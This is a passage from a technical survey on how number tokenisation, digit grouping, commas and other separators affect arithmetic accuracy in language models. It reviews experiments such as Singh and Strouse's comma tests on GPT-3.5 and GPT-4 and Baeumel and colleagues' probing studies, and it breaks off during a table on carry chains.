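When a token covers several digits, the network doesn't receive them separately. Nothing in the ID or the vector of 208 marks a 2, a 0 and an 8, so the model has to learn in training that 208 ends in the same digit as 48 and 978, and likewise for every other such token. Large models learn this. Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from the vectors of single-token numbers. It was almost perfect for GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3, and right about 87 per cent of the time for a transformer of about 300 million parameters that they had trained on 10 billion tokens of text.

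Larger tokens also mean more combinations. There are 100 ordered pairs of single digits, or 200 cases with and without an incoming carry, but a million ordered pairs of three-digit tokens. A model that adds remainders on circles can avoid memorising a million sums, but it must place a thousand vectors correctly on those circles instead of ten.

Digit-level tokenisation avoids both problems but uses more tokens. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the number 100 takes one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in the Mistral and Phi models it covers, which add a token for a leading space. Long numbers therefore take up about three times as many tokens in the model's input and need about three times as many forward passes to write, though each extra pass gives the model another chance to compute.

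Place value causes difficulty under either scheme. When a model with one token per digit reads 8302080, the opening 8 could mean eight, eighty or eight million, depending on how many digits follow. The model can work out each digit's place only at later positions, once the number has ended. Right-to-left grouping narrows the possibilities but doesn't remove the problem. In 8|302|080, the opening token could mean eight, eight thousand or eight million, but not eighty. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of digit-level text and proposes marking each three-digit group with a suffix for its place value.

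### Tokens in the question and tokens in the answer

A tokeniser splits the numbers in both the question and the answer. Language models normally use the same scheme for both, so it is hard to tell which split matters more. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two in an experiment published in September 2026.

One study trained 720 small transformers from scratch to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999. Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. A number such as 347 was either one token or three in the question, and likewise in the answer, independently of the question, which gave four types of model. Within each type, the models differed only in their training settings and random starting weights. Numbers split into digits began with the lowest digit, so 347 became 7, 4, 3 and the models did not need to look ahead for carries.

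The table gives the average accuracy of the five best models of each type on 500 sums that they had not seen in training.

| Question | Answer | Whole answer right | Hundreds digit | Tens digit | Units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| digits | one token | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| one token per number | digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
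| one token per number | one token | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

The models with whole-number tokens throughout got the hundreds digit right far more often than the units digit, and almost every wrong answer had a wrong units digit. The units digit is the easiest to get right when adding column by column. These are the kind of mistakes one would expect from an estimate, although Baeumel and colleagues did not test how the models arrived at their answers.

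Baeumel and colleagues argue that the answer's tokens matter most, because they determine what the model has to work out in one forward pass and how training corrects it. If the right answer is 578 and the model writes it as one token, training applies one penalty to the whole number. A model that favours 579 gets no credit for the two digits it has right, and the penalty doesn't show that the 9 was the mistake. If the model writes each digit as a separate token, the chance of guessing the whole answer at random is still one in a thousand, but each digit has its own penalty, so training can correct them one at a time.

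Switching either the question or the answer from whole-number tokens to digits raises accuracy from 85 to about 99 per cent, so the accuracies in the table don't show that the answer's format matters more than the question's. For that, Baeumel and colleagues rely more on how training went. Models that used digits throughout learned quickly from every random start, while those that used whole-number tokens throughout learned unreliably. The mixed models had training curves like those of the unmixed models that wrote answers the same way, even though the two read questions differently.

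A second run, with the highest digit first as in ordinary writing, gives clearer support. The four best models of each type that answered in digits all scored 100 per cent, whether they read the question as digits or as whole numbers. The best models that answered in one token averaged about 96 per cent when they read digits and 90 per cent when they read whole numbers. Since accuracy in the one-token group also varied with how the models read the question, the answer's tokens do not fully explain the results.

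Baeumel and colleagues also used probes to test which answer digits the model represented at the equals sign, before it wrote anything. In the main experiment, models that wrote the answer one digit at a time represented only the units digit, which they wrote first. Probes for the tens and hundreds did little better than chance at every layer. In models that wrote the answer as one token, probes recovered all three digits by the last layer. Again, the results depended on the tokens in the answer, not those in the question.

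When a model writes the highest digit first, a carry can change that digit. In this order, the probes' accuracy on the second digit rose from 11 to 29 per cent for models that read and wrote single digits, and from 12 to 69 per cent for those that read whole numbers and wrote single digits. These models apparently computed ahead only as far as the current digit required. If larger models do the same, a model with one token per digit may begin writing an answer before it has computed the rest. A low probe score doesn't prove that a digit was absent, because the model may hold it in a form the probe can't detect.

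The experiment tested three-digit addition, mostly with an unusual digit order, in tiny networks trained only on sums. Real language models are very different, and Baeumel and colleagues say they can't predict the size of the effect in practice. Their earlier work provides some indirect evidence from larger models. They found separate internal pathways for hundreds, tens and units in models with multi-digit tokens, but only one such pathway in digit-level models. Those models use the same tokeniser for the question and the answer, so the finding can't show which of the two is responsible for the difference.

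If tokenisation affects how hard a task is, comparisons between models need to account for it. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split numbers into tokens. Another 83 (69 per cent of the total) compared digit-level models with multi-digit ones without mentioning the difference. Of the rest, 20 tested only one kind of model, and six used models whose tokenisers Baeumel and colleagues couldn't identify. The difference in tokenisation may have affected some of those 83 comparisons much more than others, but readers can't tell which from the papers.

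### Training the same model with different tokenisers

Altıntaş and colleagues warn against judging tokenisers by comparing finished models such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3, because those models also differ in training data, length of training and design. A fairer test is to train the same kind of model several times, changing only the tokeniser.

Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes such a test. The company trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on the same mixture of web text, mathematics and code, totalling about 120 billion tokens. It used GPT-2's tokeniser, Llama 3's three-digit tokeniser and DeepSeek's digit-level one, plus versions of the first two that grouped digits from the right. The test covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of whole numbers and decimals, and each prompt included five solved examples.

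| Digits | GPT-2's byte-pair encoding | Three-digit, from the left | Three-digit, from the right | Digit-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

The digit-level model did clearly better than the others from three digits upwards. Separate digits made arithmetic easier to learn, but the model still got 86 per cent of the five-digit problems wrong. The tokenisers differed less on word problems. Grouping digits from the right helped little with GPT-2's tokeniser, probably because that tokeniser splits the groups irregularly anyway.

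The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. A larger vocabulary needs more parameters for its token vectors, so Hugging Face gave those models fewer layers to keep the total constant. Fewer layers mean fewer steps of computation per token, which could hurt arithmetic. But GPT-2's tokeniser has the smallest vocabulary of the three, so its model had the most layers, and it still did worst. The number of layers therefore can't explain the ranking. The tokenisers also split ordinary words differently. Comparing the two versions of Llama 3's tokeniser avoids that problem because they differ only in how they group digits, and the gap between them was a few percentage points.

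Kreitner and colleagues found the same ranking with small GPT-2-style models, which they trained on text and on 30 million examples of each numerical task. Splitting numbers into single digits consistently worked better than splitting them into three-digit groups, but it used the most tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites another controlled study with the same result. The advantage of single digits therefore seems reliable for small models that answer directly. The models in these experiments were all far smaller than current commercial ones, which may have seen enough examples to make up much of the difference.

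Meister looked for properties of a tokeniser that would predict such results without the need to train a model. In controlled experiments, measures of how different tokenisers handled digits correlated with accuracy on tasks. One measure compares a tokeniser's cuts with the places where commas would go. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts 8302080 at neither of the two correct places. A digit-level tokeniser cuts at both, but its four additional cuts lower its score. Right-to-left groups of three therefore score best on this measure, whereas Hugging Face got its best results on longer numbers with single digits.

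### Tokenisers and the codes for numbers

The tokeniser also affects whether a model learns to represent numbers on circles. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of about 300 million parameters only on addition. When each number and each total fitted in one token, a classifier could recover almost nothing about remainders from the models' representations of numbers, which varied even with the random starting weights. One run learned its training sums and then suddenly began to get new ones right, while another with the same optimiser but different starting weights never did. When the numbers had up to nine digits and took up several tokens, every run learned clear representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and got new sums right.

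Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what each answer token has to contain. Take 5,700 + 2,600 = 8,300, with the digits grouped from the right. The last tokens of the two numbers are 700 and 600. They total 1,300, but the answer's last token is 300, and the 1 carries into the next group. In general, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching groups and γᵢ is an incoming carry of 0 or 1, the answer token is

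cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. Numbers that differ by 1,000 have to lead to the same token, so a circle is a natural way to represent them. A circle with a period of 1,000 also makes room for shorter periods that divide it evenly, such as 2, 5 and 10. If every total fits in one token and stays below 1,000, nothing ever wraps around, and the model has no particular reason to use circles.

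The two sets of runs also differed in the length of the numbers, so Fu and colleagues trained models on the same six-digit sums with two tokenisers. The models with three-digit tokens developed the codes with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but those whose tokeniser gave most six-digit numbers a single token did not. This is good evidence that the tokeniser itself caused the difference.

The explanation depends on two conditions. The formula holds only if the groups line up by place value. The models in the experiment also used the same vectors for reading tokens and for scoring answers, so what the answers required directly shaped the number vectors. Besides learning these codes from addition, models can learn them from the contexts in which numbers appear in ordinary text.

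In both this study and the one by Baeumel and colleagues, small models had trouble learning to add from scratch when every number was a single token. Splitting numbers uses more tokens, but it can make addition easier to learn because it turns one large problem into smaller ones that repeat, so practice on one group of digits can help with the others.

### One token for any number

Some researchers have given every number a single token, however long the number is. A vocabulary can't list every number, so these designs use one general number token and a fixed formula that writes the value into the token's vector. This keeps the token sequence short, and the model doesn't have to learn a separate code for each number, but whether it can calculate with them depends on the formula.

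xVal represents a number by scaling a learned vector by the number's value, so nearby numbers have nearby vectors. This makes it well suited to interpolation, which means estimating values between known examples. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* notes that xVal gives up exact digits in return for this smoothness. When Kreitner and colleagues tested xVal on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, it did poorly on every task, mainly because of its limited precision.

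Models using FoNE, which stores a number as positions on circles, learned to add in the same tests but struggled with multiplication and division. Kreitner and colleagues tried putting the logarithm of each number on the circles instead. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms, so multiplication became easy, but addition no longer had a simple rule. Their attempts to combine both versions in one model failed.

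They then proposed BitTokens, which uses the 64-bit format in which computers commonly store decimal numbers:

value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2ᴱ⁻¹⁰²³

One bit gives the sign s, 11 bits give the exponent E, and 52 bits give the fraction f. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2², and 10 is 1.25 × 2³. Each bit becomes one entry of the vector, with the value −1 or 1. Another 64 entries hold the number's reciprocal to help with division. The format distinguishes 15 to 17 significant decimal digits, more than the eight needed for 29,617,238.

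Multiplication is fairly simple in this form. The model multiplies the two leading parts, adds the exponents and combines the signs. For example, 6 × 10 becomes (1.5 × 2²) × (1.25 × 2³) = 1.875 × 2⁵ = 60. To add two numbers, the model first has to shift one of them so that the places match.

The model predicts all the bits of an answer at once, and an output layer rounds each one to 0 or 1. Training scores each bit separately, so it trains the model to give exact answers rather than good estimates. A guess that is closer in value can have more wrong bits. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), then 8 (1000) has all four bits wrong and 3 (0011) has only one wrong, although 8 is closer.

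| Encoding | How it stores a number | What small models could compute | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVal | one vector multiplied by the value | smooth approximations | exact digits, and every task in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues |
| FoNE | positions on circles | addition | multiplication and division |
| BitTokens | the bits of a 64-bit number | comparison, addition, multiplication and division, almost perfectly | powers, standard deviations and averages |

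These results qualify the argument about output tokens. A model with BitTokens produces a whole number in one forward pass and gets almost every product right, whereas the small models with ordinary whole-number tokens had trouble with three-digit sums. One difference is that training corrects each bit of a BitToken separately, much as it corrects each digit when digits have their own tokens. Separate correction may therefore matter more than the number of passes. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, including the amount of training data and how the input numbers are encoded.

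The number of passes still matters for longer calculations. When Kreitner and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the harder tasks, digit-level and three-digit tokens were better than every single-token design at averaging a list of numbers. They attribute this to the extra passes, which let a model refine its answer one piece at a time. All the methods struggled with powers and standard deviations, which require several operations in a row.

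Kreitner and colleagues have tested BitTokens only in small models. A commercial model that used them would also need a reliable way to recognise numbers in text, preserve formatting such as leading zeros, and decide how many decimal places to print.

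## What commas, spaces and other separators change

Users can't replace a finished model's tokeniser, but they can often change where it splits a number by typing commas. In OpenAI's tokenisers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, no token contains both a digit and a comma, so every comma forces a split. The table shows the effect on 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536.

| | Digit tokens without commas | Digit tokens with commas |
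|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Commas split the problem into three small sums: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Each total is one of the answer's tokens. Other problems may require carrying a 1 from one group to the next, but the groups still line up.

Without commas, a model can still add the tokens in pairs, because both numbers have seven digits. The totals are 1182, 1153 and 6, and carrying the 1 from 1153 gives 1183, 153 and 6. But the answer is one digit longer than either number, and the tokeniser splits it from the left into 118, 315 and 36. So the model has to move the last digit of 1183 to the start of the second token, and the last digit of 153 to the start of the third.

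Grouping from the left also makes it harder to find a digit's place value. The units digit has its own token in a seven-digit number such as 8302080, shares one with the tens digit in an eight-digit number, and shares one with the tens and hundreds digits in a nine-digit number. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator module built into Llama 3.1 8B. A version that lined digits up from the right often failed to train, because the token holding a given place depended on the length of the number.

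### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse measured how commas in numbers affected addition by OpenAI's 2023 models. The two numbers in each problem had seven, eight or nine digits each, and there were ten problems for each of the nine combinations of lengths, 90 in all. Each problem followed eight solved examples in the same format.

| Model (March 2023 version) | Without commas | With commas |
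|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Commas cut GPT-3.5's wrong answers from 22 to 2 and GPT-4's from 14 to 1. With one solved example instead of eight, GPT-3.5 got 68.5 per cent right without commas and 95.6 per cent with them.

People usually write large numbers with commas, so the commas might have helped by making the format more familiar rather than by grouping the digits. Singh and Strouse therefore tried a space, a full stop, a dollar sign and a hash in the same positions, writing the first number as 8#302#080, for example. GPT-3.5 did about as well with these marks as with commas, although hardly anyone writes numbers with hashes.

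Commas also add tokens, and every extra token gives the model another forward pass. To test whether this extra computation improves accuracy, Singh and Strouse put commas where the tokeniser would have split the number anyway, as in 830,208,0. This produced the same number of tokens as normal commas, but accuracy stayed low, often below that for plain digits. GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of such numbers, as if to complete the last group. In another test, extra spaces around the plus and equals signs lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, close to the 247 of the version with commas, but this didn't improve accuracy either.

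The best evidence that grouping matters comes from comparing separators in the two sets of positions, because the separators and the number of tokens are the same and only the places where the number is split differ. Familiarity may still have a small effect, since readers are more used to groups of three digits counted from the end.

### The fourth digit

Without commas, GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on additions whose answer had more digits than either number being added, as in the example above. Singh and Strouse wrote 1,300 new additions in which the two numbers and the answer each had seven to nine digits, with 100 additions for each possible combination of lengths. Without commas, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 94 per cent of the 900 additions in which the answer was as long as the longer number, but 8.25 per cent of the 400 in which the answer was longer than both.

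This is enough to explain the errors in the first experiment. GPT-3.5 got 22 of the 90 sums wrong. If the numbers were spread evenly within each digit length, about 21 of the sums would have had an answer with more digits than either number.

Of the replies to the 400 problems with longer answers, 33 were right, two were invalid or had the wrong length, and 365 were wrong but had the right length. In all 365, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Some also had mistakes in the fifth, sixth or seventh digit.

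Carries do not seem to explain why GPT-3.5 did worse when the answer was longer than both numbers. Such an answer always requires a carry out of the leftmost column, but GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern when the same problems had commas. Its accuracy on the remaining problems also did not depend on how many carries they needed.

The fourth digit of the answer is the first digit of its second token. In the example, it is the 3 in 1183, which has to move from the first total to the second token. A model that adds tokens in pairs but fails to move this digit would get 118 right and the next digit wrong, as GPT-3.5 did. Singh and Strouse attribute the error to misaligned tokens but don't settle how the misalignment causes it. Failing to move digits can't be the whole explanation, because the seventh digit has to move in the same way, from the second total to the third token, and GPT-3.5 got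 it wrong only some of the time.

Their results also show that not every kind of misalignment does harm, since GPT-3.5 could evidently usually add misaligned numbers as long as the answer lined up with the longer one. Without commas, a seven-digit number and an eight-digit number are misaligned because their first tokens cover different places. Of the 900 problems with no extra digit in the answer, 600 combined numbers of different lengths. GPT-3.5 made only 56 mistakes on all 900, so it got at least 90 per cent of those 600 right.

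In nearly all the other mistakes, the last digit of a token was one too high or too low. With commas, GPT-3.5 got 25 of the 1,300 problems wrong, and 24 of those mistakes were of this kind. Without commas, 51 of the 56 mistakes on the 900 problems were. A carry from the group to its right changes this digit, so the model had probably missed a carry or added one that wasn't there.

### Calculated or guessed

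Singh and Strouse say these patterns suggest that the model's calculations are "systematic rather than approximate". They use "approximate" to mean loosely matching the new problem to similar ones in the training text. Cognitive scientists often argue the same way about people. A pupil who always makes the same mistake in the same place is probably following a faulty procedure.

The pattern does rule out one kind of approximation, in which GPT-3.5 works out a single noisy total and writes it down. If the total were accurate to about half a per cent, the first three digits would usually be right, but every digit from the fourth onwards would be close to random. GPT-3.5 often got all the digits after the fourth right.

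Loose matching is harder to rule out. If GPT-3.5 were loosely matching familiar numbers from memory, it should tend to replace the right token with a more common one. Singh and Strouse estimated how common each token is from the order in which byte-pair encoding created it. When the numbers had no commas, the wrong token was more common than the right one in only 56 per cent of mistakes. The measure is rough, but this result gives little support to the idea that GPT-3.5 was matching from memory.

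GPT-3.5's probabilities for the fourth digit show that the procedure breaks down there. Singh and Strouse used entropy to measure how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and an even choice among ten has an entropy of 2.30. OpenAI reported probabilities for only the five most probable tokens, so the figures below are lower bounds.

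| Case | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Longer answers, fourth digit wrong | 2.07 |
| Longer answers, all digits right | 2.06 |
| Off-by-one mistakes | about 0.45 |
| Right answers to other problems | about 0.03 |

The model's confidence in the fourth digit was equally low whether the digit was right or wrong. It got the digit right 8.25 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent expected from random choice, so even its 33 right answers included a guessed digit. The wrong digits were slightly closer to the right one than random digits would be, which suggests that some weak information about the right digit still affected the output.

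In every off-by-one mistake, by contrast, the model ranked the right token second, so it had narrowed the answer to two candidates and output the wrong one.

GPT-3.5's errors were therefore "systematic" in their position, but not in the digit it wrote there. A pupil with a faulty procedure would write the same wrong digit each time, whereas GPT-3.5 had no consistent answer for that digit. Its reply to one of these sums was mostly calculation, with a guess in the middle. Because the first three digits were correct, the result was always within 1 per cent of the right answer and could easily be mistaken for an estimate.

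### Commas in the question and in the answer

Commas usually change the tokens of both the question and the answer. To find out which matters, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 questions without commas, along with solved examples that showed it how to reply. When the examples repeated the problem with commas and then gave the answer with commas, accuracy rose nearly to the level for questions that had commas from the start. When the examples gave only the answer with commas, accuracy improved much less.

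They conclude that the model needs the question written in the better grouping. They also point out that GPT-3.5 converted one grouping into the other when it wrote the problem out, but did not do so within a forward pass.

Alignment explains this result as well. If the model reads 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 but has to write 11|831|536, the groups still don't match. Adding commas only to the answer also misaligns sums that lined up before. When two seven-digit numbers have a seven-digit sum, all three are grouped 3-3-1 without commas, but an answer with commas is grouped 1-3-3. Repeating the problem with commas gives its numbers the same grouping as the answer.

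Singh and Strouse also tried the opposite, with commas in the question and none in the answer. After one example, GPT-3.5 followed the requested format only 13.3 per cent of the time and otherwise kept the commas. After eight examples it did so 98.9 per cent of the time, but its accuracy was lower. Grouping the digits well in the question therefore did not preserve accuracy when the answer grouped them differently.

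This does not necessarily contradict the claim by Baeumel and colleagues that the tokens of the answer matter most, because the two experiments varied different things. Baeumel and colleagues changed how many digits one token holds. Their numbers and answers always had three digits, with zeros in front where necessary, so the token boundaries always lined up. Singh and Strouse kept tokens of up to three digits and changed only where the numbers were split. The size of the answer's tokens may determine how much a model has to work out in one pass, and their alignment with the tokens of the input numbers may determine how easily it can find the digits it needs.

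Another difference is that Baeumel and colleagues trained each model from scratch on its own combination of formats, while GPT-3.5 had only a few examples in the prompt to learn from. With enough training on questions without commas and answers with them, GPT-3.5 might have learned to regroup the digits internally. Training small models on longer sums, with the token boundaries in the question and the answer set separately, could test both explanations.

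Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, changed how digits were grouped without adding separators. They bypassed Llama 3.1 8B's tokeniser and fed the model different tokens for the same text. This is possible because a vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a number, even though the tokeniser always picks the same one. The test had 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, such as 8492079913 + 4877278482. The model got 36.5 per cent right with its usual groups, 849|207|991|3, and 70.2 per cent right with groups counted from the end, 8|492|079|913.

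This is the clearest evidence that grouping itself matters, because the model received no commas and no extra tokens. It's less clear why the change in grouping helped. The two numbers line up under either grouping, since both have ten digits. Zheng and colleagues do not report how Llama grouped the digits of its answers. In their other tests, models generally replied in their usual tokens even when the question used unusual ones. If Llama did the same here, its accuracy nearly doubled even though the question and answer were grouped differently. That would support Singh and Strouse's view that the question's grouping matters, but it would also be evidence against alignment as the main reason.

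### Spaces and digit counts

Before developers gave tokenisers regular rules for digits, researchers often put a space or comma between all the digits of a number. This was useful with GPT-3, whose tokeniser split numbers irregularly, because a number written with spaces, such as 7 1 1, always splits into single digits. In GPT-4's tokeniser, however, each space before a digit is a separate token, so writing 8302080 as 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 increases it from three tokens to thirteen.

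Earlier researchers proposed adding spaces at random places inside training numbers to stop a model from linking a digit's position to its place value, according to *NumeroLogic* (Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues, 2024). A model trained only on sums of a fixed length can learn that the third symbol is always, say, the hundreds digit, and then fail when numbers get longer. This is a training method, so typing random spaces into a question for a finished model wouldn't have the same effect.

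*NumeroLogic* puts the number of digits in front of each number, so 42 becomes 2:42 and 8302080 becomes 7:8302080. This prefix shows that the first 8 in 8302080 stands for eight million before the model reads the remaining digits. When the model writes an answer, it has to give the number of digits before it writes the first one.

Schwartz and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on five tasks at once, with every character as its own token. They then trained Llama 2 7B further on similar tasks with longer numbers. The table shows accuracy on whole numbers.

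| Model and task | Plain numbers | With digit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 3-digit addition | 88.4% | 99.96% |
| Small model, 3-digit subtraction | 73.8% | 97.2% |
| Small model, 2-digit multiplication | 13.8% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, 5-digit addition | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, 5-digit subtraction | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, 3-digit multiplication | 34.2% | 35.3% |

The small model improved greatly, and the larger one, Llama 2, only a little. Llama 2 already got almost all the additions and subtractions right. It had plenty of room to improve at multiplication, but gained only about one percentage point. It gained more on decimals, where multiplication accuracy rose from 24.7 to 31.0 per cent. A small gain in multiplication makes sense, because a digit count gives the place of the first digit but the model still has to do the multiplying.

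Both models read numbers one digit at a time, so none of these gains came from better grouping.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested digit counts on only one side of the sum. In their table, the small model's accuracy on additions is 98.1 per cent with counts only in the question, 89.3 per cent with counts only in the answer, and 88.4 per cent with plain numbers. The caption agrees with the table, but in the text they write that counts in the answer had the stronger effect. If the table is right, this is another case in which the format of the question mattered more, which suggests that reading the question was the harder part.

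Including a digit count in its answers to Singh and Strouse's problems would probably have helped GPT-3.5 little, because it nearly always got the length right and still got the fourth digit wrong.

### Number formats in later models

When Singh and Strouse repeated their test on newer OpenAI models, two later versions of GPT-3.5 still did much worse without commas. The gap was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models are better at overcoming a poor grouping of digits, and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so this is only a plausible guess.

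In January 2026, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues published a broader test in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. They wrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, using whole numbers and decimals of one to eight digits. They gave nine models the same problems written without separators and in six formats from different parts of the world. The four large models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024 and 2025.

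Some models did at least as well with commas in the usual American and British positions as with plain numbers. The benefit seems much smaller than it was for GPT-3.5. But many of these problems used short numbers, which commas hardly affect, so the test would have shown a smaller benefit even if the models had not changed. GPT-4o still groups digits from the left, according to Meister, so it could still make mistakes on long sums without commas.

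The other five formats generally lowered accuracy. Reddy and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of each format from the effects of number length, operation and prompt. The last column of the table converts their coefficients into odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), with the first format set to 1.

| Format | Example | Share of formatted numbers in samples of training text | Relative odds of a right answer |
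|---|---|---|---|
| comma for thousands, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 63% | 1 |
| thin space, decimal point | 922 436.38 | 8% | 0.37 |
| apostrophe, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | 2% | 0.28 |
| Indian grouping, decimal point | 9,22,436.38 | 10% | 0.26 |
| thin space, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | 10% | 0.23 |
| point for thousands, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | 7% | 0.10 |

If a model got 95 per cent of problems right in the first format, an odds ratio of 0.10 would mean it got about 66 per cent right in the last format.

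Tokenisation can't explain most of these differences. GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts 922,436.38 and 922.436,38 into the same groups of digits, with only the punctuation swapped. It is more likely that the model misreads the number. When a point separates thousands, 4.359 means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but an American reader would take it for a little over four. Reddy and colleagues add that digits separated by points often appear in training text as internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

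GPT-3.5, by contrast, did about equally well with commas, full stops and hashes. Singh and Strouse used only whole numbers, so a full stop couldn't be a decimal point, and they showed the model eight examples of the format. Two solved examples also helped in the newer study, improving performance by 20 to 60 per cent when the task was to reply in the same format as the question. Just naming the separators in the prompt did very little.

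Reddy and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced the digits themselves. They wrote the problems in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, but kept the instructions in English. The large models' accuracy fell by between 66 and 87 per cent on average. As with GPT-3.5 and commas, the models could convert most of the numbers into ordinary digits when asked, but did not reliably do so while calculating. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, converted 92 per cent correctly. A list in the prompt that matched each digit to its ordinary form helped the most.

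### When a separator should make no difference

If commas help because of how they group digits, they shouldn't help where they leave the groups unchanged. Numbers of up to three digits have no comma and fit in one token. A six-digit number such as 302080 splits into 302 and 080 with or without a comma. Commas could still help with six-digit numbers if they change the groups in the answer. In 830208 + 352945 = 1183153, the tokeniser cuts the seven-digit answer into 118, 315 and 3 when there are no commas, and these groups don't line up by place value with those in the two six-digit numbers.

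Commas should also be unnecessary for Trinity Large, the model that Sirovatka and colleagues describe, because its tokeniser already counts groups from the end.

A comma also can't regroup digits in models that give every digit its own token, although it might still help a little by marking the thousands. Gemini 2.5 Pro is such a model, according to Reddy and colleagues. It did consistently badly on problems with separators, even when they accepted answers in any format. They suggest that splitting numbers into many small tokens contributed to the poor results, but say it can't be the whole cause.

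The paper's own results give good reason to doubt that single-digit tokens were the main cause of Gemini's worse performance with separators. Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, also splits numbers into single digits, yet at its best it did about as well on formatted numbers as the large models. Gemini's single-digit tokens were also the same with or without separators, so they can't by themselves explain the drop. Something in Gemini's training or in how it followed the prompts seems more likely, but Google has not published enough about the model to tell.

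## Carries, digit order and multi-digit multiplication

Models that give every digit its own token still get worse at addition as the numbers get longer. The Qwen2.5 models tokenize numbers this way, and *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, reports their accuracy on 200 sums of each length.

| Digits in each number | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
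| 3 | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | 1% | 64% | 88% |
| 20 | 0% | 2% | 40% |

Grouping can't explain this decline, because no token holds more than one digit. Single-digit tokens also don't guarantee accuracy on short sums. SmolLM2 1.7B uses them too, but it got none of its three-digit sums right, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B got 90 per cent right. Better training on arithmetic probably explains Qwen's higher score, though the test doesn't isolate the effect of training.

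In the notes to his contest for tiny adders, Papailiopoulos divides addition into three tasks: matching digits by place, adding each pair, and passing carries along. Separate digit tokens mainly help with adding the pairs. The model still has to match the digits and compute the carries before it writes the columns they come from.

### Carry chains

4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, and 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. The problems differ only in their last digit, but the answers share no digits. In 4,999 + 5,000, every column totals nine, so there are no carries. In 4,999 + 5,001, the ones column totals ten, and its carry raises the tens column from nine to ten. The same then happens in the hundreds and thousands. For these two sums, a model that writes the highest digit first must start with either 9 or 1, and the correct choice depends on the ones column.

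When two numbers are added, a column whose digits total eight or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits total ten or more always does. A column that totals nine produces a carry only if it receives one. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) therefore measures the length of a carry chain by the longest run of columns that total nine. With random digits, only one column in ten totals nine, so a model can usually work out the carry into a column from just the column to its right.

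### Looking one digit ahead

In 2025, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models do this. They tested Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which write one digit per token, and Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three. Each problem had 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each count.

The first experiment used probes to find what a model represents just before it writes the first of three answer digits. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well. At every layer, they got the units digit right less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. In Llama, which writes all three digits at once, the probes could read all of them.

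This suggested a simple rule, in which the model adds the two hundreds digits and estimates the carry from the tens column alone. In 147 + 293, the tens column totals 13, so there must be a carry. In 147 + 255, it totals 9, so there is a carry only if the units column produces one, and a model that ignores the units has to guess. To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums of each of five kinds and checked the first digit of the answers.

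| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no carries, tens don't total nine | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| tens total nine, carry passes through | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
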